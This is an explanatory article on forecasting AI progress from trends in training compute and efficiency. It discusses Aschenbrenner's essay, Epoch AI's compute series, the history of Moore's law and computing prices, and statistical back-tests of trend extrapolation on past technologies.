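# Forecasting AI companies' progress from long-run trends in computing power and training efficiency

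## What the trend argument says and the terms it uses

Trend extrapolation is one of several methods for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters measure how fast the inputs to AI development have grown, chiefly the computation companies use to train a model and the efficiency of that training. They assume this growth will continue at about the same rate for some years, then infer what future models will be able to do from the projected inputs. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is an earlier example of a similar trend. The inputs to AI have lately grown several times faster than that, which is why the forecasts sound dramatic.

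Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known statement of the argument in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He reaches that conclusion mostly by adding up projected gains in computing power and training efficiency.

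### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is about 3.2×. OOMs are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying growth factors. Aschenbrenner starts from the computation used to train leading models, which had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies spent more. Training had also become more efficient, by roughly 0.5 OOM a year. His best data on efficiency come from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, where researchers published their methods openly. For language models, he finds a similar rate with wider error bars. He advises readers to "trust the trendline" because, he says, individual discoveries look random but the long-run rate is predictable.

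He adds to these "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it on human feedback, letting it work through a problem step by step, and giving it tools. He offers no annual rate for this, but he does cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's set of multi-step tasks, GPT-4's base model succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a version with later training, tools and supporting software nearly 40%. He guesses that gains from unhobbling are about as large as those from the other two, but concedes that they are hard to put on the same scale. He therefore leaves them out of his OOM count and treats them as an additional change in kind, from a chatbot to something like a remote co-worker.

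He then calibrates against the recent past. Between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) Aschenbrenner counts 4.5 to 6 OOMs of compute and efficiency together, and he likens the difference in ability to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. By the end of 2027 he expects another 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of 5, and hence another jump of about that size. (Half an OOM plus half an OOM over four years makes four, not five. The calendar accounts for some of the gap, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the end of 2027 is nearly five years later. He also thought it plausible that computing clusters would grow by three OOMs where the trend gives two.)

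The essay is more hedged than its slogans. Aschenbrenner says the error bars are large, and he sees a real chance that progress stalls because developers run out of internet text to train on. He also expects progress to slow after the early 2030s, because companies cannot go much beyond a trillion-dollar cluster and the gains from specialising chips for AI come only once.

### The vocabulary

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. Aschenbrenner reproduces estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI of about 4×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵ for GPT-4. A later Epoch AI summary gives about 5×10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of at the time.

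Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of data, for a language model mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Aschenbrenner's OOMs describe base models, the product of pre-training, while much of what he calls unhobbling happens after pre-training.

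Training efficiency, which many authors call algorithmic efficiency, means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²³ FLOP some years later, efficiency rose tenfold. The halving time is how long the required compute takes to fall by half, and a doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double.

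Effective compute combines the two:

$$E(t) = C(t) \times A(t)$$

where $C(t)$ is training compute in year $t$ and $A(t)$ is the gain in efficiency since a base year, in which $A = 1$. If a model has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 as the base year, it should perform like a model that someone trained with 10²⁷ actual FLOP and 2023 methods. Nobody need ever have trained that second model, so the quantity is partly hypothetical. The term also has a rival use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, defines effective compute as the amount of research labour that a stock of chips supplies by running finished models. His numbers and Aschenbrenner's do not measure the same thing.

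What ties compute to performance is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In its simplest form it reads

$$L(C) = L_\infty + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the model's error (for a language model, its error in predicting text), $L_\infty$ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, say, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that such relationships have held over six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that these are empirical regularities, which may break down at scales nobody has tried.

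### The sum

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months. That is 1.5 halvings a year, so efficiency grows 2^1.5, or about 2.8×, a year. This is close to the 3× a year that Bengio and colleagues report for language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 2.8 × 5, or about 14×, a year and about 2,800× over three years. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), that is 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15 a year, or 3.45 over three years.

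Other estimates reach similar totals from somewhat different factors. *From AGI to ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues first published in June 2026, multiplies 1.5× a year from better hardware, 2.5× from growing investment and 3× from better algorithms. The product is 11.25× a year, which the report rounds down to 10×.

| | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Over three years |
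|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2× (0.5 OOM) | 3.2× (0.5 OOM) | 10× (1.0 OOM) | 1,000× |
| Genewein and colleagues, before rounding | 3.75× (0.57 OOM) | 3× (0.48 OOM) | 11.25× (1.05 OOM) | 1,400× |
| Worked example | 5× (0.70 OOM) | 2.8× (0.45 OOM) | 14× (1.15 OOM) | 2,800× |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the authors draw on overlapping data and the efficiency figure is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence behind the 3× rate cannot rule out anything from 2× to 6×. Annual differences compound, so with compute growing 5× a year, that range alone puts the three-year total anywhere between 1,000× and 27,000×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. At 60×, the three-year total would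 be 27 million×.

### Three claims inside one argument

Aschenbrenner's argument combines three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately: that past growth was regular, that it will continue for a stated period, and that growth in effective compute is a good guide to what models and companies will do.

Regularity is a claim about past growth. It would be false if the measured growth rate changed a great deal with the starting year or the choice of models, or if a few one-off inventions accounted for most of the gain in efficiency. Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that accumulate. If they are right, there is some reason to expect a smooth curve, since the luck of individual discoveries would average out. Uncertainty about the growth rate is in principle a separate problem, because growth could be perfectly steady at 2× or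 at 6×. In practice, Tadepalli finds that estimates of the efficiency rate disagree by an order of magnitude across sources, which makes it hard to show that the underlying rate stayed constant.

A forecast that growth "will continue" needs an end date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027. Bengio and colleagues consider what happens if training compute grows 5× a year until 2030, which would make the largest runs about 3,000 times bigger, and they judge this technically feasible. Genewein and colleagues work through the supposition that growth continues at 10× a year for another decade, a factor of ten billion. Each projection fails if growth drops clearly below the stated rate before the stated year, however regular past growth was. Long-run growth can stop, as it did for passenger aircraft speeds, which rose from 1930 to 1960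 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Early signs that the trend in frontier training compute is ending could appear in chip supply and investment. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year according to Epoch AI, much more slowly than the compute in frontier training runs. The leading laboratories have been able to expand faster than the world's supply because others held much of that supply. Epoch AI expects that the laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. A fall in investment could end the trend sooner.

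The argument depends most on its claim about what models and companies will do, which is also the claim least supported by calculation. In the scaling law above, with $\alpha$ at 0.05, the 3.45 OOMs from the worked example reduce the removable part of the prediction error by about a third. The formula can't be used to work out whether that reduction would let a model do an engineer's job. Aschenbrenner makes that connection through his comparison to schoolchildren, and he describes the extrapolation as rough and qualitative. Genewein and colleagues accept the growth rate but say that it is compatible with linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. On their account, the amount of compute is easier to forecast than the capabilities that will result from it.

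Refuting this claim requires a prediction written down in advance. The claim would fail if models reached the projected effective compute on schedule but lacked the predicted abilities, or if abilities improved in large steps without a matching rise in effective compute. Aschenbrenner named an ability and a year, and critics have begun to score his intermediate forecasts. The link between training compute and progress can weaken, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 illustrates. Bengio and colleagues report that it improved in line with scaling laws and that OpenAI discontinued it anyway. Its successor, GPT-5, beat it on a range of tests, probably with less training compute. That result is consistent with the effective-compute claim, because effective compute also counts better methods. A forecast based on training compute alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, and neither measure would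 have predicted which model OpenAI would keep.

Some authors skip the step. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates a trend of AI capabilities doubling every seven months to systems "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The figure of seven months probably comes from the doubling time that Bengio and colleagues give for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. A task 5,000 times as long is well defined, but it is unclear what a model 5,000 times as capable would be.

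### Who uses such forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives trend extrapolation its own heading beside expert surveys, prediction markets and "compute-centric" models. Language models mostly drafted the review's text under the researchers' direction. Compute-centric models typically add an anchor, such as an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and estimate when training runs will reach it. Plain extrapolation follows the measured series without an anchor. The reviewers like that it is grounded in observable data and that several independent trends can be checked against one another. They object that it assumes continuity, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and that the relation between measurable scores and general intelligence is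 unclear. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and when it affects society, a distinction that a single forecast date tends to blur.

Companies and investors use the same reasoning to decide what to build. According to Bengio and colleagues, many use scaling laws to guide major investments. The trend therefore depends partly on people believing in it, since the money that keeps compute growing comes from people who expect that growth to be profitable.

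The argument matters for government rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds through 2030, giving a median projection and conservative and aggressive scenarios. Rising efficiency makes any fixed threshold less effective. *The Closing Window* points out that once developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the rule specifies, regulators have to lower the threshold, and that eventually such a model can be trained on small clusters that nobody monitors.

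Forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development also use these rates. Tadepalli simulates AI progress with no growth in chips or human staff and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. When the simulations are ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, the acceleration occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

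## The measured record of processing power, from transistor counts to AI training runs

The longest records of growth in computing are of hardware. People were extrapolating from them decades before anyone counted the FLOP in an AI training run, so they show how exponential trends in computing change pace and sometimes stop over long periods. They also track one cause of today's growth in training compute, since better chips make larger training runs affordable.

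### Moore's law

Moore's law began as a forecast about manufacturing cost by Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. At any given time, some number of components therefore gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put that number at 50 and noted that it had been doubling about every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

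He had only about four years of data, but his forecast held up. He had expected about ten doublings over the decade, and *Better, Cheaper Chips*, in the Los Angeles Times, counts nine.

A decade later, Moore, by then at Intel, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly using less of the chip's surface for isolation and wiring. He saw nothing that would soon stop chips from growing or lines from shrinking, but he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness, because components already covered nearly as much of the surface as they could. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about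 two years by the end of the 1970s. According to the Los Angeles Times, the doubling time has averaged 21 months since 1975.

The revision came out well because Moore did more than extend the line. He asked of each source of growth how much room it had left. (The 18-month doubling that many people attribute to him appears in neither paper.)

### Price-performance since the nineteenth century

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) tracks how much computation a dollar bought from 1850 to 2006, which transistor counts don't measure. The series starts with a person calculating by hand. Nordhaus defined one unit of computing power as that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by the time an addition took and later ones by broader formulas and eventually standard test suites, then linked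 these measures into one series. After inflation, the price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

Averaged over the whole span, that is 19% a year, a rate that hardly any period actually had.

| Period | Fall in price, per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
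| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

Nordhaus gives these rates in logarithmic form, in which a fall of 74% in a year means the price drops by a little over half. His best estimate for the date of the big break in the trend is 1944, when electronic machines were just arriving. He could not explain why progress was slow around the 1970s.

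The rates also depend on the measure used. Nordhaus scored 30 personal computers from a single 11-month period on two commercial test suites. Performance per dollar improved at 38% a year on one suite and 24% on the other, and the publishers couldn't explain the difference to him. Official American price indexes for computers, which economists mostly build from the prices of components and features, fell by 23% a year between 1969 and 2004. His own series fell by more than 50% a year over roughly the same period.

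Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, sees this history as one continuous curve. In a piece on the website Edge, he calls Moore's law the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing and argues that exhausting one technology creates pressure to develop the next. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors took over. By his figures, given in *transcending moores law* (2009), a blog post with an updated version of his chart, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every two years through the earlier changes of technology, and then every year for 30 years. The curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so on his account the growth rate is rising.

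Nordhaus's figures mostly agree with Kurzweil's account for the years since 1945. As relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors succeeded one another, the price of computing kept falling fast, and after 1985 it halved roughly every year. Before 1945 the two accounts conflict. At Kurzweil's rate the price would have halved every two years, but Nordhaus finds that it fell by about 1% a year between the late nineteenth century and the period 1900–1939, even though electromechanical machines appeared in that time. Some of the conflict probably comes from their methods, since Kurzweil plots the best machine of each period and Nordhaus fits his line to every machine with usable data. Nordhaus also warns of large errors in the early figures.

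The two accounts imply different forecasts. If growth speeds up by its own momentum, as Kurzweil believes, the next change of technology should bring faster progress still. If the arrival of electronics was a one-off event that lifted growth from almost nothing to 40% a year, the record contains only one great acceleration and offers no basis for predicting when another will come. Even the post-war record supports only a loose version of Kurzweil's claim. Progress continued through each change of technology, but at rates between 22% and 74% a year, which compound over a decade to a ninefold and a 1,700-fold improvement respectively.

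### Clock speeds stall

Moore noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this into a design rule in 1974, which engineers now call Dennard scaling. A transistor that switches on and off uses power of roughly

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where $C$ here stands for its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), $V$ for the voltage and $f$ for the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor $\kappa$. Capacitance falls by $\kappa$, they can lower the voltage by $\kappa$, and they can raise the frequency by $\kappa$. Each transistor then uses $1/\kappa^2$ of the power, and $\kappa^2$ times as many fit into the same area. The chip runs faster and gets no hotter.

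In the mid-2000s this stopped working. Transistors leak current when they are supposed to be off, and the leakage grows as designers lower the voltage at which they switch. This kept voltage roughly fixed, so the same shrink and rise in frequency would have multiplied the power per unit of area by $\kappa^2$ and overheated the chips. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but stopped raising the clock speed much, and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip.

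Nordhaus's data end at almost exactly this point. The median machine in his sample for 2000–2006 ran at 1.8 gigahertz, and clock speeds had been rising by about 28% a year since the 1990s. Ordinary processors in 2026 run at a few gigahertz, whereas extending that growth rate would have predicted about 1,000.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which accounts for new types of chip and for cloud computing, finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after clock speeds stalled. The decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, about a decade later. A forecast made in 2000 from decades of smooth data could therefore have been right about transistors, roughly right about cost and wrong by a factor of several hundred about clock speed. A forecaster has to choose the series that governs the outcome of interest. For a program that must carry out its steps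 one after another, that series was clock speed. Training neural networks depended less on clock speed, because it consists largely of multiplications that many processors can do at once. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) recounts that by 2010 researchers commonly trained large models on graphics processors, which are built for such parallel work.

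### What kept Moore's law regular

Transistor counts doubled about every two years partly because Moore had predicted they would; no physical law requires that pace. The Computer History Museum describes his prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy that became a driving principle of the semiconductor industry. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers also published joint roadmaps setting out what each new generation of chips would require and by when. A company that expected its rivals to meet those dates had good reason to spend what it took to meet them too, and the makers of production equipment knew when to have their machines ready.

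Sustaining the usual doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report in The Register on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in research productivity in semiconductors at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, each researcher's contribution halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every decade to maintain the same growth rate.

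The straight line on Moore's chart therefore depended on exponential growth in the people and money devoted to research, which the chart did not show. If research effort had stayed at its early-1970s level, the doubling time would have lengthened long before anyone reached a physical limit. Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity across a broad range of industries. This gives some reason to trust a trend while its inputs are still growing, and to look first at those inputs when asking how long it will last.

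### Estimating the compute of a training run

Transistor counts come from the manufacturer, but someone usually has to work out the number of FLOP used in an AI training run. There are two common ways to do this.

One is to count the arithmetic. A language model processes its training text in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, training compute is therefore about

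$$C \approx 6ND$$

The other way starts from the hardware:

$$C \approx n \times s \times u \times T$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $s$ the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, $u$ the utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve in practice) and $T$ the length of the run in seconds.

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model of July 2024 to estimate its training compute in two ways. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting the arithmetic operations gives 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³, or 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 1.11×10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format Meta mainly used, and utilisation was around 40%. Multiplying these gives 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP, about 15% more than the first estimate.

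The two methods do not always agree so closely. Sevilla and colleagues compared them on a few papers and found differences of up to a factor of two, so they allowed for an error of that size in every estimate. Doubling one estimate barely changes a trend that spans many factors of ten, but it matters more when comparing two particular models. The researchers also count only the final training run, because papers rarely report the trial runs that came before it.

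### How fast training compute has grown

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published the first well-known series, *AI and Compute*. They used 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year, far faster than anything in the hardware record. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, chosen mainly for citations, historical importance or advances on the state of the art. Several of these researchers later founded Epoch AI, which maintains the current series.

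| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models, 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models, September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models, 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
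| Sevilla and colleagues | Largest models only, September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable models since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Over five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 200,000-fold, while compute that doubles every 5.6 months grows about 1,700-fold.

Much of the gap comes from the different periods the two analyses covered. When Sevilla and colleagues cut their data to roughly the years OpenAI had covered, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The result is sensitive to stopping at the end of 2017, just after DeepMind had trained a few exceptionally large game-playing systems, but moving the start of the modern era from 2010 to 2012 made almost no difference.

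One of these was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game of Go. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI's analysis. By the estimates then current, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had taken only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10²⁰ FLOP and GPT-3 at 3.1×10²³, a ratio of nearly 500, so on these figures there was no such stall. The new estimate also implies slower growth within OpenAI's own series. That series opened with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which is listed at 4.7×10¹⁷ FLOP. The increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero now implies a doubling time of 5.8 months, compared with the 3.4 months OpenAI reported. A comparison of two systems can't replace a fit to 15, but if the new estimate is right, OpenAI's figure was due in large part to an overestimate of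 AlphaGo Zero's compute.

The choice of which models to include is just as open. Sevilla and colleagues proposed that a separate class of very large models began with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as the rest, and that amount then grew more slowly. They picked these models by eye, then set a statistical cut-off to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. By field, they found doubling times of 4.8 months for language and 6.0 months for vision, but no consistent trend for games.

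Epoch AI's current series covers 428 notable models since 2010. Its headline growth rate for training compute is 4.4× a year, but the regression below it gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 5.2×. Epoch doesn't explain the difference on the page. It is within the margin of error, but over ten years the higher rate would produce about twice as much compute. The interval measures uncertainty in the slope of the trend line, and individual models lie far from that line. In one week around the start of September 2023, researchers published Swift, a drone-racing system that took 5.3×10¹⁶ FLOP to train, and Falcon-180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi that took about 70 million times as much.

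Tracking only the largest training run creates a different problem, because the record moves in jumps. In Epoch AI's list, the record rose only from 6.6×10²¹ FLOP in September 2016, set by Google's translation system GNMT, to 8.7×10²¹ by August 2019, so a forecaster that summer could reasonably have concluded that the growth was over. By the end of October 2019, the record had reached 1.1×10²³, a thirteenfold rise in about two months.

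Because compute grew in jumps, the measured growth rate depends on the starting point. From AlexNet to Grok 4 in July 2025, compute grew 5.1× a year. Starting from GNMT the rate is 3.6×, and from GPT-3 it is 4.2×. Starting from GPT-2 it is 7×, because GPT-2 was well below the frontier. GNMT, trained over two years earlier, had used more than three times as much compute. This affects Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4. On Epoch AI's present estimates, raw compute grew almost tenfold a year between those two models, roughly twice the frontier rate, partly because OpenAI was catching up with Google. Readers who attribute the visible improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to four years of ordinary trend growth will therefore expect too much from the next four years.

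The long-run growth rate of training compute has been fairly stable. Sevilla and colleagues estimated it at 4.4× a year using data to early 2022, and Epoch AI's headline figure is still 4.4× with over three more years of data and several times as many models. The same research group produced both estimates, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it is evidence against a sharp change in the growth rate after 2022.

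### Where the growth came from

In the hardware formula for $C$, growth in compute must come from more chips, faster chips, longer runs or better utilisation. Epoch AI names the first three as the sources of the growth since 2020 but gives no shares for them. The growth can, however, be split between higher spending and more compute per dollar. Training compute has grown 5× a year and the cost of training 3.5× a year, so the compute that a dollar buys has grown by 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4×, a year. Higher spending accounts for 0.54 of the 0.70 orders of magnitude that training compute gains each year, a bit more than three quarters. This spending covers both more chips and longer runs, since a developer pays for each chip-hour either way.

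The price-performance of AI chips gives a rough check. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on them has bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed 5×, but the periods differ, so the close match is partly luck.

If budgets stopped rising and developers did not lengthen their training runs, training compute would grow at about 1.4× to 1.5× a year. It grew at the same rate between 1952 and 2010, roughly keeping pace with Moore's law. Growth since 2010 combines that hardware trend with a much faster rise in spending. Moore's 1975 exercise of splitting a trend into its parts is useful here too, because the hardware part has decades of history behind it and the spending part only about 15 years. At 3.5× a year, the cost of a leading run rises twelvefold every two years, and how long companies can keep paying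 for that depends more on finance and supply than on the past trend.

Chip price-performance also improves less smoothly than an annual rate suggests. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100, grew to more than half of new spending. Because price-performance rises when buyers switch to a new generation, a forecaster who measured it in mid-2024 would have found almost no progress, while one who measured only the following period would have greatly overestimated the trend. Estimates of growth in new computing capacity also depend on the starting date. Capacity additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT, before growth settled at its present 2.5× a year.

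Even the averaged 49% is slower than the improvement of about 84% a year implied by Nordhaus's figures for 1995 to 2006, although he measured general-purpose computers on other tests. This lower rate fits the slowdown since the mid-2010s that Coyle and Hampton report. Training compute has kept growing several-fold a year even though chips' performance per dollar has probably been improving more slowly than it did around 2000.

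### What developers no longer publish

The record is weakest for the models that matter most to a forecast. The leading closed developers have largely stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data and chip numbers. Epoch AI drops any model for which it has no compute figure, and the results are easy to see in its list. The last of Google's Gemini models on it dates from February 2024, and the last of Anthropic's Claude models from February 2025. GPT-5 is missing, although two much smaller models that OpenAI released openly in the same month are there. (GPT-5 may well have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its absence need not hide a record.)

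Only three models on the list exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: GPT-4.5 at 2.1×10²⁶, Grok 3 at 3.5×10²⁶ and Grok 4 at 5.0×10²⁶. Two of the three come from xAI, so the most recent part of the frontier trend depends heavily on estimates for one company. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, which is harder to check when the developer doesn't confirm any of them.

The list ends in September 2025. If the largest run had kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4, some developer would have trained a model with about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. The largest run in the list is a fifth of that size. We can't tell from the published figures whether growth has slowed or companies have stopped reporting it.

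## Tests of trend extrapolation on past technologies

The series on AI training runs covers only about 15 years, and few forecasts about advanced AI have come due. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Older technologies provide much more data for testing. In a back-test, also called hindcasting, a researcher takes a long cost series, extrapolates from the data up to a certain year and compares the result with what happened afterwards. Chemicals and memory chips are imperfect stand-ins for AI, but tests on them show how large extrapolation errors usually are and how fast they grow.

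### Which rule forecasts best

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists now apply Wright's law to many products, as a rival to a generalised Moore's law in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$\text{Moore: } y = B e^{-at} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } y = B x^{-w}$$

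Here $y$ is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, $t$ is time in years, $x$ is cumulative production, and $a$, $w$ and $B$ are fitted constants. If $w$ is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, grouped as chemicals, hardware, energy and other. Each series ran for 10 to 39 years. The researchers forecast from every feasible starting year to every later year and analysed 37,745 errors. The four other rules were Wright's law with a one-year lag; Goddard's rule, which used only annual production, on the theory that economies of scale lower costs; and two rules that combined several variables. One of these two, proposed by Nordhaus, used time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but, as is typical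 of overfitting, forecast badly, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison because its forecasts were so poor.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Goddard's rule did worse at short range. The differences between the rules were small. The typical error, converted from the logarithmic scale that Nagy and colleagues used, was about 10% one year ahead and a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead. At ten years, the typical error for every rule was a factor of between roughly 1.4 and 1.7. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of rule. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

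Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially too. If cumulative production is $x = Ae^{gt}$, Moore's law turns into Wright's law with $w = a/g$, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues estimated $a$, $g$ and $w$ separately for each technology and found that $w$ was close to $a/g$.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, gave Wright's law a further advantage. They tested it on 51 technologies and supplied the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. It still only slightly outperformed Moore's law. Their explanation is that adding up production over many years smooths out its ups and downs. The yearly growth of Japanese beer production, for example, varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, but the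 growth of cumulative production varied by less than 2. A series that smooth is hard to tell apart from the calendar. (Other researchers have found larger differences. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which Wright's law was vastly better, and work by Christopher Magee and colleagues on fields where costs fell exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially.)

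The two laws give different forecasts once production departs from its trend. Under Moore's law, progress continues on schedule whatever companies do, whereas under Wright's law it slows when production growth slows. If training efficiency follows Wright's law, with experiments or computing power in place of production, a fall in AI investment would slow both factors of effective compute at once. The laws' similar accuracy in the past doesn't show which is right. The best test would be a case where something other than price changed production abruptly. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of military production in the Second World War, which indicates that higher demand did lower prices but that a simple time trend predicted them about equally well.

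### How errors grow with the horizon

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong the extended line is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this. They treat the natural logarithm of cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of a technology's price changes each year by a constant drift $\mu$, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$, the yearly volatility. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the price by 20%, later changes start from the new, higher price, whereas an ordinary trend line implies that the price will return to the line.

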